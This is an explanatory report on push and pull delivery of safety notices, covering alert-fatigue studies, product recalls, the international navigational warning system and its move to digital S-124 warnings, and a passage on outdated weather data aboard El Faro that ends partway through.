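# Push and pull delivery of safety notices to operators and users

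## What are push and pull delivery, and what does each cost?

A safety notice tells people about a hazard, defect or vulnerability that they may need to act on. Examples include flood warnings, product recalls, reports of closed runways and bulletins about software flaws. There are two basic ways to deliver a notice. In push delivery, the issuer sends it to the people concerned without their asking each time. In pull delivery, the issuer publishes it and they must look it up or request it.

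People may never look up a notice posted on a website, and they may ignore one sent to their inbox because thirty others came the same week. Shipping authorities, aviation regulators and software companies have had to decide which notices to send and which to leave for people to find. Suppliers of AI models face the same decision when they discover a flaw in a model that customers already run.

### Push, pull and subscription

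MIT's *Push or Pull?* explains the difference with an example from news. A newspaper that emails headlines to its readers is pushing the news, while people who visit a news website are pulling it. Likewise, a carmaker that writes to every registered owner about a faulty airbag is using push, and a driver who types the car's serial number into a recall website is using pull. Subscription combines the two, since people ask once and then receive each new notice, as when a resident signs up for a town's flood alerts by text message.

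For safety purposes, whether delivery counts as push or pull depends on how much the person has to do. When an email program fetches mail from its server every few minutes, an engineer would call that pull, but here it counts as push because the message arrives without the user doing anything. According to *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the research, phone makers introduced push notifications so that users no longer had to keep checking for anything new.

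Push delivery does not always require the recipient's name and address. A mobile network can broadcast to every phone in an area, and a siren can warn people who don't have a phone. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of household goods. Its *Recall Effectiveness* (2018), a request for information from industry, distinguishes direct notice to a known buyer from targeted notice to a group that probably includes buyers, for instance through search advertisements.

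Many systems mix the two methods. An email saying that a file is ready to download pushes the notice, but the reader must pull the file. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (Baseman, Revere and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which some health workers received text messages of at most 160 characters about current health threats, each linking to a web page with the rest.

### From a known hazard to a protected person

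Several things have to go right, in turn, before a notice protects anyone:

1. The issuer decides to warn.
2. The issuer finds an address for the people concerned, or an area to broadcast to.
3. The notice gets through.
4. The recipient notices it.
5. The recipient understands it and sees that it applies to them.
6. The recipient acts in time.

The chances of success at each step multiply, so modest losses at each step become a large loss overall. Hypothetically, if each of the six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). Issuers often quote their reach, the share of affected people to whom they deliver a notice, but this leaves out every step after delivery.

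Pull delivery spares the issuer from finding recipients and delivering notices to them, but recipients have to think to look, know where to look, and pick out the entry that applies to them.

Push alerts can fail at any stage between the issuer and the recipient. *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), a set of rules proposed by the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, cites a comment from APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, that officials use alerting systems less when the alerts reach places that are not in danger. According to the FCC, one large US carrier repeats each phone alert every minute for as long as the alert is active, while some others broadcast it once. A person who briefly loses signal, or drives into the danger area ten minutes later, may get the alert on one network and miss it on another.

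The standard account of how people decide whether to act on a warning is *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012). People must first receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. They then weigh the threat, the ways they could protect themselves and how far they trust the source before deciding what to do. Even then, a lack of money or a car may stop them from acting. Lindell and Perry cite a tornado at Saragosa, Texas, where warnings went out on English-language radio but residents listened to Spanish-language stations. They add that panic is rare, and that people who respond badly to disasters more often lack information than judgment. Jargon also makes warnings harder to understand. KERA News (2025) reports that fewer than 30% of people correctly understood some specialised weather terms, including flood advisories.

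People who understand a warning may still not act on it at once. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) reviews several decades of research and describes a nearly universal delay, during which people ask others whether the warning is real and what they are doing about it. Researchers call this milling, and it happens whatever the hazard or technology, so faster delivery does not remove it. The message's content can shorten it. The National Academies found that people respond better and sooner when a message says what to do, by when, where the danger is, what the hazard is and what it could do, and who is sending the warning.

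### Having to know that there is something to look for

The basic weakness of pull delivery is that people have to look for a notice before they know it exists. Someone who does not know that their heater has a dangerous defect has no reason to search a recall list on any particular day. The only remedy is to check regularly, and almost every check finds nothing. Checking one supplier's page for five minutes a week takes more than four hours a year, and most households and companies depend on many suppliers.

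In the CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts 2018* (2018), Carol Cave, a deputy director at the agency, described an analysis of 865 closed recall cases. Consumers returned, repaired or replaced about 50% of the products in their hands when the company could contact all or nearly all of the buyers directly, but only 6% when it relied on a press release, often because it did not know who the buyers were. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives the agency staff's conclusion that direct notice works best.

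The gap is probably real, but nobody ran this as an experiment, and the products differed. Two of the cases with very high response involved personal emergency transmitters, whose owners had good reason to care whether they worked. Price also mattered. Consumers corrected about 4% of products costing under $20 and about 32% of those costing $10,000 or more. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, points out that owners may throw a cheap product away, which removes the danger but isn't counted in the figures. Still, price can hardly explain the whole gap, because even the most expensive products averaged well below 50%. A press release is also not pure pull, since some owners see the story on the news without looking for it.

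Subscription fixes part of the problem because people need to remember only once, to sign up, but most do not. KERA News reports that in a 2024 survey by FEMA, the US emergency management agency, only 32% of Americans said they had signed up for local alerts. Sign-up rates can also vary widely between areas. OPB's *Oregon emergency alert system more popular in rural areas than metro area* (2026) gives an enrolment rate of 13% for the Multnomah County area, which includes Portland, and most of those enrolled were city employees. Several rural counties had rates above 100%, probably because people had signed up more than once, so a high enrolment rate does not guarantee high reach.

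Federal phone alerts, by contrast, go to Americans unless they switch them off. The research organisation RAND surveyed more than 80,000 people within hours of a national test in 2023, and about 91% of adults with working mobile phones had received the alert, according to The Alerting Authority, a podcast on emergency warnings. The two surveys measured different things, so the gap between 32% and 91% is only a rough guide, but it is large enough to suggest that the default matters a great deal. RAND had to ask people because the broadcast is one-way, so the sender can't tell whether a phone received the alert or its owner read it.

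### The arithmetic of waiting and reach

To compare the two methods, suppose that a hazard leaves people two days to act, and that everyone who sees the notice in that time acts on it.

Someone who checks the issuer's website every 7 days has a 2 in 7 chance, or 29%, of seeing the notice within 2 days, assuming their last check was equally likely to fall on any day. Suppose instead that the issuer sends the notice, that it reaches 80% of the people concerned, and that half of those read it within 2 days. That protects 40%. If the issuer does both, a person misses the notice only when both methods fail, which happens with probability 5/7 × 0.6, or 43%, so 57% are protected.

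| Method (invented numbers) | Share protected within 2 days |
|---|---|
| Weekly check of a website | 29% |
| Sent notice: 80% reach, half read it in time | 40% |
| Both | 57% |
| Sent notice when overload halves the reading rate | 20% |
| Both, when overload halves the reading rate | 43% |

The 57% is a generous estimate because it is calculated as if the two methods fail independently. People who read their email promptly are probably the same people who check websites, and the more the two groups overlap, the less the second method adds. The 29% is also generous, because it is calculated as if everybody checks the website. If only half of the people concerned know the website exists, pull protects 14%.

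Push has the greatest advantage when people have little time to act. If they have one hour instead of two days, a weekly checker's chance of seeing the notice in time drops to about 0.6%, which makes pull practically useless. If they have a full week, every weekly checker sees the notice, while push still reaches only 80% of people. Push's advantage therefore shrinks or reverses when people have weeks to respond.

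Alert overload causes the largest drop in the table. If recipients get so many unimportant notices that they read only a quarter in time instead of half, the figure for push falls from 40% to 20%, below that for the weekly check. Estimating how likely this is requires evidence about attention.

### Alert overload

Alert overload occurs when people pay less attention to important notices because they receive too many unimportant ones. Most researchers call it alert fatigue or warning fatigue. Pilots and members of the public in places with frequent phone alerts complain of it, but much of the measurement comes from medicine, where computers log each alert and the clinician's response.

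Baseman and colleagues worked with 528 doctors, pharmacists, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and vets around Seattle. They sent most of them a public health message every quarter and telephoned 5 to 10 days later to ask what it had been about. Some also received messages from the local health department's mailing lists. For every extra message a week from those lists, the odds of remembering the study's message fell by 41%, so a 50% chance of remembering would drop to about 37%. To catch people who say yes to everything, the interviewers also asked about a topic that no one had sent, and they did not count people who said yes to it as remembering.

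The researchers randomly assigned people to email, fax or text message, but they did not control how many other messages each person received. That number depended largely on whether the person had joined the mailing lists, and people who join may differ in other ways. The researchers also measured whether people remembered routine messages, rather than whether they acted on one in an emergency.

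Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked at behaviour instead. They analysed more than 1.2 million reminders that 112 clinicians in and around New York received when they opened patients' records, such as a prompt that a vaccination was due. The typical clinician got over 4,000 a year and accepted about a fifth of them. The likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and a further 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

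If each added reminder caused that 30% drop at every volume, which the data cannot establish, more reminders would eventually lead to fewer actions. Take a clinician who accepts 40% of reminders when each visit brings one. The rate would be 28% at two per visit, 20% at three and 14% at four. The number accepted per visit would rise from 0.40 to 0.56 to 0.59, then fall to 0.55. The fourth reminder would therefore reduce the number accepted, as well as taking time to dismiss.

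Not all the research agrees. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, and a later study with the same result. Overriding an alert is also often the right decision, because the clinician has information that the software lacks. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, counted 30 studies in which alerts had mainly negative effects, 14 with positive effects and 4 with mixed ones. It seems likely that a high volume of alerts hurts attention, but how much it does so in any given setting is far less certain, and the 41% and 30% figures can't be assumed to hold in other fields.

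The remedy for falling attention depends on its cause, and Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations. One is cognitive overload, in which people cannot pick out the useful notices from the useless ones, so the remedy is to send fewer useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which people tire of any notice they see repeatedly, so the remedy is to change how it looks. The data favoured overload. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one of six newly introduced reminders, and that one was for flu vaccination, which patients late in the season had probably already received elsewhere. An earlier study found the opposite for alerts about recruiting patients to a clinical trial, with responses falling from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders is a small sample, so desensitisation may still play some part.

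Members of the public can turn off a channel as well as ignore its notices. In *Opting Out*, Sutton and Wood (2025) trace warning fatigue to the frequency, relevance and content of alerts, and list opting out among its consequences. RAND found that people in the states that issued the most Amber Alerts, which ask the public to help find abducted children, were also the most likely to opt out of those and other emergency alerts. Texas had the highest opt-out rate, at 29.5%, according to CBS News. A comparison between states cannot prove that the Amber Alerts caused people to opt out. But someone who opts out because of one kind of notice may also miss tornado warnings until they change the setting back.

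Some unwanted alerts result from engineering faults. The FCC found that carriers number alerts differently, so a phone that roams between networks can display the same alert twice. It suspects that a similar fault within one carrier's network produced some of the duplicates during the 2025 Los Angeles County wildfires. In local tests in 2022, more than two thirds of the phones able to check their own location still displayed alerts meant for other areas, often, it seems, because the owner had turned location services off. The FCC has proposed a common identification number for each alert and tighter limits on how far alerts may reach beyond their target areas.

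The way senders work also adds noise. *Factors Associated With Opting Out of Automated Text and Telephone Messages* observes that health care systems usually set up messages for one clinical purpose at a time and rarely count how many each patient gets in total. Each sender sees the benefit of its own notice, but the added noise mostly weakens other senders' notices.

Cutting notices also moves some of the work back to the recipient. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians reported fatigue where useful alerts were missing and they had to search for the information themselves. One needed six clicks to get a single answer.

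### When to send

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out how a computer should decide whether to interrupt someone about a new email. Their starting point is that people look at their messages from time to time anyway. They call the gap between unprompted looks the inspection interval. An alert is worth only what it saves by bringing the message forward. With their probabilities replaced by averages, the calculation is:

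*net value of an alert = loss per day of delay × days of delay saved − cost of interruption*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each day of delay costs $50. For someone who checks weekly and last looked yesterday, an alert read at once saves six days, or $300. For someone who checks every morning, it saves at most $50. If the interruption costs $60, the issuer should alert the weekly checker but not the daily one. Horvitz and colleagues also show why grouping can help. One alert containing several messages provides their combined value with a single, somewhat larger interruption. Grouping suits minor notices, which can wait for a weekly digest.

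For safety notices, the rule must also account for two facts. The issuer often does not know whether the hazard affects a particular recipient, and interrupting recipients reduces their attention to later notices. The rule then is to send a notice when its expected benefit exceeds the harm from interrupting the recipient, including that lost attention. The expected benefit is the chance that the hazard affects the recipient, times the chance that earlier notice changes what they do, times the loss avoided.

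In a hypothetical case, a supplier finds a flaw in one version of its product. One customer in 100 runs that version, and the supplier can't tell which. Early notice would lead 30% of the affected customers to act differently, saving each of those who do $20,000. For the average customer, the notice is worth 0.01 × 0.3 × $20,000, or $60, and reading it takes $5 of their time. If an irrelevant notice also lowers the chance that a customer reads the next relevant one by one percentage point, and reading that one would be worth $6,000, the lost attention costs about another $60. The supplier then does slightly better to publish the notice without sending it. If the supplier can find out who runs the flawed version, it can send the notice only to those customers, for whom it is worth $6,000 on average against $5 of reading time.

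These figures are all invented, and in practice the attention term is the hardest to estimate because the studies disagree so much. Issuers can still use the rule to rank notices without estimating each term. Some decide in advance what to push, as international hydrographers do with a list of the hazards that justify a broadcast to ships. The example also shows why it is worth keeping records of who owns or runs what, since they make each notice more valuable and reduce the number of irrelevant ones. Art Botterell made the same point about phone alerts in a comment that the FCC quotes, saying that people rarely mind them when the warning is relevant to them where they are.

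### What pull does well

Pull delivery barely interrupts readers because they choose when to look, which makes it the natural method for planning. A captain preparing a voyage or an engineer choosing which version of a program to install wants everything relevant at once, when making the decision, and would get little from receiving it piecemeal over the previous year.

A published record also serves people who were not on the list when a notice was sent, such as someone who buys a heater second-hand or takes over a computer system from a colleague who has left. It can also hold far more detail than people would tolerate in their inboxes. A manufacturer can list every model and serial number with the right repair for each, and an owner needs to read only the line for their own heater.

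Pull is useful even to people who have already received a notice. The research on milling found that they look for confirmation before they act, and a false message can look like a real one. The FCC notes that US broadcasters may still relay emergency messages that carry no digital signature, and it has proposed to end that. A recipient who finds the same warning, in the same words, on the issuer's website can quickly confirm that it is genuine, and should spend less time asking neighbours.

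## Which warnings must every ship receive without asking?

International law requires larger ships to carry equipment that picks up urgent warnings about the waters around them, and to keep listening throughout the voyage. Crews do not sign up for these warnings, and they cannot turn off the most serious types. Governments began building the system after three ships sank at almost the same spot in the English Channel within seven weeks.

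### The wrecks of 1971

On 11 January 1971 the tanker Texaco Caribbean collided with a freighter, broke apart and sank. The next day a German cargo ship, the Brandenburg, hit the wreckage and sank too. In late February a Greek ship, the Niki, also hit the wreckage and sank, even though a light vessel and buoys marked the site by then. About 50 people died in the three sinkings.

Countries marked wrecks in different ways, and the disaster led to a common system of buoys. The disaster also drew attention to radio warnings, which each country broadcast in its own format and on its own schedule, so a ship on a long voyage had to know which stations to listen to and when. During the 1970s the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), through which national chart-making offices cooperate, worked with the forerunner of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates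 shipping, to draw up a single World-Wide Navigational Warning Service. The service is now part of a wider distress and safety system that governments adopted in 1988 and had fully in place by 1999, according to the IHO's *Dissemination Challenges for Navigational Warnings to support S-100* (2023).

### From the coordinator to the bridge

The service divides the seas into 21 areas, called NAVAREAs, and each has a coordinator, usually a national hydrographic office or maritime agency. Suppose a ship reports losing several containers overboard. The coordinator checks the report against an IMO list of subjects that justify a warning, including drifting hazards, new wrecks, failed lights and missile firings. It then writes a short text in English giving the hazard and its position, adds a serial number and decides how urgent the message is. For hazards close to shore, a national coordinator usually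 issues a coastal warning instead.

The list does not settle every case. A severe solar storm in May 2024 threatened ships' radios and navigation instruments, but coordinators had no clear guidance on when to warn about such events, according to the IHO's *Report of the Sixteenth Meeting of the WWNWS Sub Committee (WWNWS16)* (2024). Early findings presented at the same meeting, on warnings about rocket launches and falling debris, indicated that ships were more likely to change course for a small, well-defined danger area than for a very large one, which they may have no practical way to avoid.

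Near the coast, the warning goes out by NAVTEX, a radio service that sends text on 518 kHz. Stations reach a few hundred nautical miles (Argentina's reach 280). They share the frequency with their neighbours, so each normally transmits for ten minutes every four hours. Stations do not wait for their turn to send a warning with the top priority, VITAL. In China, staff listen to the frequency and transmit at once if it is free. If another station is using it, they ask that station to stop.

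Farther out, satellites carry the warning by enhanced group call, which sends one transmission to all the ship terminals in a chosen area. The satellite company Inmarsat offers this service as SafetyNET, and its competitor Iridium offers it as SafetyCast. Some coordinators also use high-frequency radio, which travels much farther than NAVTEX.

Coordinators repeat warnings because a ship may have been out of range or had a poor signal the first time. Peru sends all warnings in force twice a day, at 05:00 and 17:00 UTC, and sends new ones as they arrive. Coordinators also number their warnings and regularly broadcast a bulletin listing those still in force, so an officer can spot any that the ship missed. Warnings about lasting changes eventually move from push to pull. Argentina, for example, transfers warnings more than 42 days old to its published Notices to Mariners if they require a correction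 to charts or books.

### What the crew can and cannot switch off

Each NAVTEX message starts with a four-character code. The first character identifies the station, the second gives the type of message, and the last two are a serial number. EA07, for instance, is message 07 of type A (a navigational warning) from station E. The crew selects the stations that cover its route, and the receiver ignores the rest.

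The receiver also stores the codes of messages it has already received, so it does not print EA07 again four hours later. This removes one cause of alert overload. If the first copy was badly garbled, the receiver does not store the code, and it accepts the next transmission as new.

Crews cannot switch off navigational warnings, weather warnings or search and rescue messages from the stations they have selected. They can switch off some other types of message, such as routine weather forecasts and ice reports. The search and rescue category also includes warnings of pirate attacks and tsunamis, and its messages set off an alarm that someone has to cancel by hand.

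A coordinator can address a satellite message to a whole NAVAREA, a stretch of coast, or a circle or rectangle around a point. The terminal compares the address with the ship's position and discards messages meant for elsewhere. Crews can also subscribe to other areas, such as the one they will enter tomorrow. They cannot opt out of the essential warnings for the area they are in, and distress and urgency messages sound an alarm.

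Crews cannot opt out, so the system relies on senders to show restraint, and some do not. In June 2026 an IMO sub-committee asked governments to stop using NAVTEX for messages unrelated to safety information or rescue, according to InterManager's *IMO Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communication and Search and Rescue, 13th Session* (2026).

### The duty to listen

Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, governments must promptly pass on reliable reports of danger to those concerned. Regulation IV/12.2 requires ships at sea to keep a radio watch for broadcasts of maritime safety information on the frequencies used in the area where they are sailing. Since January 2024, regulation IV/7 has also required receivers that work for the entire voyage, as the IHO notes.

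The main weakness of pull is that someone on board must suspect a hazard before they can learn about it, and these rules remove that need. They don't ensure that an officer reads the message, plots it on the chart and changes course. Crews can also rely on a slower source, as the captain of the cargo ship El Faro did before it sank in a hurricane in 2015. This part of SOLAS applies only to passenger ships and to cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages, so many fishing boats and yachts don't have to carry a receiver unless national law requires it.

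A radio watch is also of little use if nobody is transmitting. According to the IHO (2026), 89.6% of coastal states can provide these warnings. That figure may be too high, since the IHO's *16th Meeting of the Worldwide Navigation Warning Service Sub-Committee* (2024) reports that participants questioned whether the measure reflected what states actually provide.

Some shore equipment is also failing. The US Coast Guard has had NAVTEX outages because its transmitters are obsolete and hard to repair, and funding replacements has been a problem, according to the GMDSS Task Force's *Newsletter and Summary Record of 10 September 2025 Meeting* (2025). The Nautical Institute's *Latest from the IMO* (2025) reports that the North African service is in disrepair and that neighbouring stations have had to help out because of disruption in the Black Sea.

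Coordinators have some protection against failures. The Arabian Sea coordinator monitors its own satellite broadcasts to check that they went out. Chile and Peru have agreed to cover for each other, and tested the arrangement in July 2024. But delegates at the IHO meeting pointed out that a coordinator who has lost all communications cannot ask a neighbour to take over.

### Does cheap internet remove the need to broadcast?

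Satellite internet has become cheaper and more common at sea, so coordinators could in principle put every warning on a website and close the radio stations. The IHO's undated note *Justifications for broadcasting MSI* lists 16 brief reasons for broadcasting. The table groups these reasons and gives a judgement on how well each holds if ships have cheap internet. It distinguishes a website that crews must check from software that fetches new warnings automatically, because cheap internet makes both possible.

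| Reason for broadcasting | Crew checks a website | Software fetches warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Ships may have no internet | Weaker | Weaker |
| Reception is free to the ship | Weaker | Weaker |
| Websites or one-to-one links may lack capacity | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
| Ships would not know there was something urgent to fetch | Stands | Gone |
| Reception is automatic and regular | Stands | Gone while connected |
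| Urgent messages get priority and sound an alarm | Stands | Gone if the software does the same |
| The receiver hides repeats | Stands | Gone |
| Messages can go to a chosen area | Stands | Gone |
| Crews must know which authority to consult | Stands | Gone if there is a reliable directory |
| Standard equipment reduces training and error | Stands | Depends on common standards |
| Websites may be down, out of date, badly designed or not in English | Stands | Partly stands, since servers can fail |
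| All ships get the same message at the same time | Stands | Partly stands, since ships may be offline |

The capacity objection is the easiest to dismiss. If 60,000 ships each downloaded a 14-kilobyte warning, the total would be 840 megabytes, which an ordinary web server can handle.

Lack of internet on board still matters, though less than it did. In June 2026, when an IMO sub-committee discussed letting ships file certain reports online, some participants doubted that ships would have the necessary internet access, InterManager reports. A broadcast is also free to the ship because the issuing authority pays to send it. An internet service needs a connection that the shipowner pays for, although a few small files would add very little cost for a ship that already has broadband.

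Most of the listed reasons are reasons not to make crews look for warnings, so they apply fully to a website but much less to internet delivery in general. Cheap internet therefore reduces the need for special radio channels far more than it reduces the need for push delivery.

### A warning too large for the radio

The hydrographers now have a practical reason to use the internet. Today's warnings are plain text, which navigation equipment cannot reliably draw on a chart, so an officer may have to plot the coordinates by hand. S-124, a digital format for navigational warnings, describes the hazard in a form that a ship's electronic chart display can show directly. It belongs to S-100, a family of standards that lets the display combine charts with layers such as currents and water levels. MarineLink's *Phase 1 of S-100 Implementation Complete* (2025) reported the operational release of S-124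 in August 2025.

The drawback of the new format is its size. The IHO estimated in 2023 that one S-124 warning would take up 12 to 14 kilobytes, because the file includes shapes, labels and information about the data itself. That is 34 to 40 times the average size of text warnings that year in NAVAREA XII, in the eastern Pacific, which was 353 bytes.

NAVTEX sends about seven characters a second, so an average text warning takes about 50 seconds. A 12-kilobyte file would take about 28 minutes, spread over three of the station's ten-minute slots, and the last part would arrive more than eight hours after the first. The IHO paper concluded that the existing radio broadcasts cannot carry S-124 and that the satellite group calls probably lack the bandwidth, at least in time for the planned start.

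NAVDAT, a faster digital radio service, could keep delivery by broadcast. The IHO's *Comment on S-124 data dissemination issues related to e-navigation* lists the questions that governments wanted answered first, including whether NAVDAT could carry S-100 data and whether it was meant to replace NAVTEX. The paper says governments were wary of any new delivery method after their difficulties introducing SafetyCast. As of June 2026, the IMO planned to introduce NAVDAT gradually alongside NAVTEX, with no fixed timetable, according to PortNews' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* (2026).

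### The five American options

In the IHO's *Future vision for S-124 dissemination* (August 2024), the United States set out five ways to deliver the new warnings. The paper starts with whether S-124 files legally count as maritime safety information, which SOLAS defines as urgent messages "broadcast to ships". If they do, the international radio rules on how shore stations must transmit such information apply to them. If they don't, issuers can use almost any channel, but the files fall outside the rules that protect the existing broadcasts.

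Four of the options combine a choice of channel with a choice of who issues the warnings.

| | Existing sea areas and coordinators | New framework, perhaps country by country |
|---|---|---|
| Protected maritime radio or satellite channels | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Secured internet, through any provider | Option 3 | Option 4 |

Protected channels would be closest to the present system, but an international radio conference would have to protect any new frequencies, in 2031 at the earliest and more likely in 2035. Satellite companies might also have to modify their systems, and might pass some of the cost on to the authorities that issue warnings.

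Keeping the existing coordinators would help keep warnings consistent. Each issuer would need approval and its own code, so that the warning on the chart matched the broadcast text. A new framework would let more countries take part, because a government could buy software instead of building a NAVTEX station and issue warnings for its own waters. But the system might then have to handle hundreds of issuers.

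Internet delivery would be almost immediate, and shipping companies could choose their own provider. The paper's two concerns are that somebody might have to monitor whether the whole system was working, and that responsibility for receiving warnings could fall to the ship's chart display.

The fifth option is to introduce the others in stages. Issuers would start with the open, internet-based arrangement of option 4, learn what worked, and add rules and possibly dedicated channels later. Authorities would pay for two systems during a long changeover, but might eventually be able to close the old one.

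The equipment determines how far the burden would shift. If the chart display checks for warnings every few minutes and sounds an alarm for urgent ones, the officer has no more to do than now, and the delivery is still push. If the officer has to select a service for each new sea area, delivery becomes a subscription that someone can forget to renew. The IHO had considered a similar system, in which ships would look up the server for an area and subscribe to its warnings.

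Even when a ship fetches warnings automatically, more can go wrong on its side than with a broadcast. A NAVTEX receiver needs power, an aerial and a station in range. An internet service needs a paid connection, valid security certificates and a server that responds. If any of these fails and the equipment doesn't report the fault, the chart looks the same as it would if no new warnings had been issued.

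The sub-committee that received the paper in September 2024 did not choose an option. Its chair found general support for eventually treating S-124 as maritime safety information. But according to the IHO report, trying to settle the question then would have held back development before mariners could judge the benefits. Existing broadcasts were to continue alongside the new format for the foreseeable future.

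### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

A year later, according to the IHO, the same sub-committee supported in principle an "as a service" model, which would give chart displays access to all S-124 warnings and would depend on internet delivery. It endorsed SECOM, a standard for secure data exchange between ship and shore, as one possible method. It also agreed that responsibility for the new warnings should at first follow the existing sea areas. This position is closest to option 3, although it does not rule out other channels.

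The sub-committee also set targets for 40% of NAVAREAs to have implemented S-124 by 2028, 70% by 2030 and all of them by 2032. Each deadline is a year later for coastal warning areas. Members could not agree to end the bulletins that list the warnings in force.

In May 2026 another IHO committee decided to keep S-124 warnings mandatory in the new generation of chart displays, as the IHO's *18th Hydrographic Services and Standards Committee* (2026) records. A month later the IMO's navigation sub-committee agreed draft guidance on sending S-100 data to ships over the internet. The guidance still needs approval from the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee, which next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Ships would still have to listen for broadcasts under SOLAS after approval, because guidance of this kind does not amend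 the treaty.

The IMO has been strengthening the duty to broadcast. A ship may carry an Inmarsat or Iridium terminal, so a coordinator who uses only one service misses ships that rely on the other. In 2024 the Maritime Safety Committee set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for sending safety information over every recognised satellite service in operation. The IMO's *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session* (2025) describes draft changes to SOLAS that would state this requirement clearly from January 2028.

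Some areas look likely to miss the deadline. InterManager reports that in June 2026 the IMO was still urging the coordinators of areas XIII, XX and XXI, which cover Russia's Pacific and Arctic waters, to introduce SafetyCast. The coordinator of area XIII had told the 2024 meeting that it was technically ready but waiting for a national authority to act.

Progress on board ships is slower still. The Nautical Institute's *New charting standards, routeing, and gyros* (2026) reported in June that no chart display able to use S-100 was on sale, although owners had been free to install one since January. It raised concerns that crews were getting no experience with the new system, and that connecting chart displays to servers on shore would expose the displays to cyberattacks. SECOM, which is meant to reduce that risk, was still being tested.

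Chart displays installed on or after 1 January 2029 must meet the S-100 standard, but those installed earlier need not. At the 2024 meeting, the software company SevenCs proposed converting S-124 warnings into a form that older displays could show. The main concern in the discussion was that the idea, if successful, could slow the development and introduction of S-124 itself. The IHO's targets count the sea areas that issue the new warnings, not the ships that can receive them, so all the areas could meet their targets by 2033 while many ships still depended on NAVTEX and satellite text.

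## What did the loss of El Faro show about warnings that had to be fetched?

The US cargo ship El Faro sank near the Bahamas on the morning of 1 October 2015, close to the eye of Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people on board died, the highest death toll from the sinking of a US commercial vessel in almost 40 years, according to the US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017). A satellite terminal on the bridge printed hurricane advisories automatically throughout the voyage, but the captain relied mainly on another source that was easier to read and hours out of date.

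The sources can be compared closely because a US Navy ship recovered El Faro's voyage recorder from about 15,000 feet down. The recorder held 26 hours of sound from the bridge, including the tone the satellite terminal made when it received a message. Email records show when the captain downloaded each weather file. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, combined the recording with the email records. Most of what follows comes from its report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017). Times are local.

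### The sources on board

El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, on the evening of 29 September for San Juan, Puerto Rico. The crew had email but no internet access. The table lists their weather sources, including some they did not use, according to the NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, an illustrated digest of the investigation.

| Source | How it arrived | What happened |
|---|---|---|
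| Satellite text | Broadcast to the ship and printed on the bridge | Officers read it and plotted the storm |
| Graphical weather files | Emailed to the captain, who had to download them and forward them to the bridge | The captain's main guide |
| Updates to the graphical files | Emailed only on request | Nobody requested them |
| Intermediate hurricane advisories | Available by email request, but not broadcast by satellite | Nobody requested them |
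| NAVTEX radio text | Broadcast to a receiver on board | The third mate reported trouble with the receiver, and there is no evidence that any weather messages arrived |
| Weather charts by radio fax | Broadcast to a receiver on board | No evidence of use |
| Coast Guard aircraft | Spoken radio broadcasts | The captain heard a hurricane warning but kept his course |
| Satellite radio and television | Public broadcasts | Officers followed the storm's growth |
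| El Yunque, a sister ship | Radio and email | Its captain reported a gust of 100 knots |

The National Hurricane Center issued its main advisory every six hours, giving the storm's position, strength and forecast track. The satellite broadcast delivered it quickly. One advisory issued at 22:49 on 30 September reached the ship at 22:53.

The Coast Guard aircraft made two broadcasts that afternoon, 24 minutes apart, telling ships to use extreme caution. The captain said "Wow", but he also said he already knew which areas were under warning. El Faro was then close to a channel that led to safer water inside the Bahamas.

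### An old picture of the storm

The graphical files came from the Bon Voyage System (BVS), a commercial program that drew the storm, wind and waves on a map and let the user step forward through the forecast. The satellite text gave coordinates, which an officer had to plot by hand. Off-duty crew members told investigators that the captain preferred BVS.

Both sources took their storm data from the National Hurricane Center, but BVS was slower. The vendor emailed a file every six hours, with only the hurricane data available 20 to 25 minutes before it was sent. The 22:49 advisory missed the cut-off for the 23:00 file by about ten minutes, so that file contained the previous advisory, which was six hours older. The 11:00 and 17:00 files had also lacked the newest advisory for this reason.

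The captain then had to download each file. He usually did so within about an hour, but he didn't download the 23:00 file for 5 hours and 41 minutes. On the morning of 30 September, a fault at the vendor caused a further delay because the new file repeated the previous file's storm data. The table uses the NTSB's times to show how old the data was at each download on the last two days.

| Captain downloaded file | File's storm data issued | Age of data | Newest main advisory issued |
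|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September, 06:08 | 29 September, 16:51 | 13 h 17 min | 30 September, 04:37 |
| 30 September, 11:24 | 30 September, 06:34 | 4 h 50 min | 30 September, 10:53 |
| 30 September, 17:47 | 30 September, 10:53 | 6 h 54 min | 30 September, 16:49 |
| 1 October, 04:45 | 30 September, 16:49 | 11 h 56 min | 1 October, 04:43 |
| 1 October, 06:09 | 30 September, 22:49 | 7 h 20 min | 1 October, 04:43 |

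The captain made his first course change, a slight turn to the south, 16 minutes after the first of these downloads. At the time, his map showed data more than 13 hours old.

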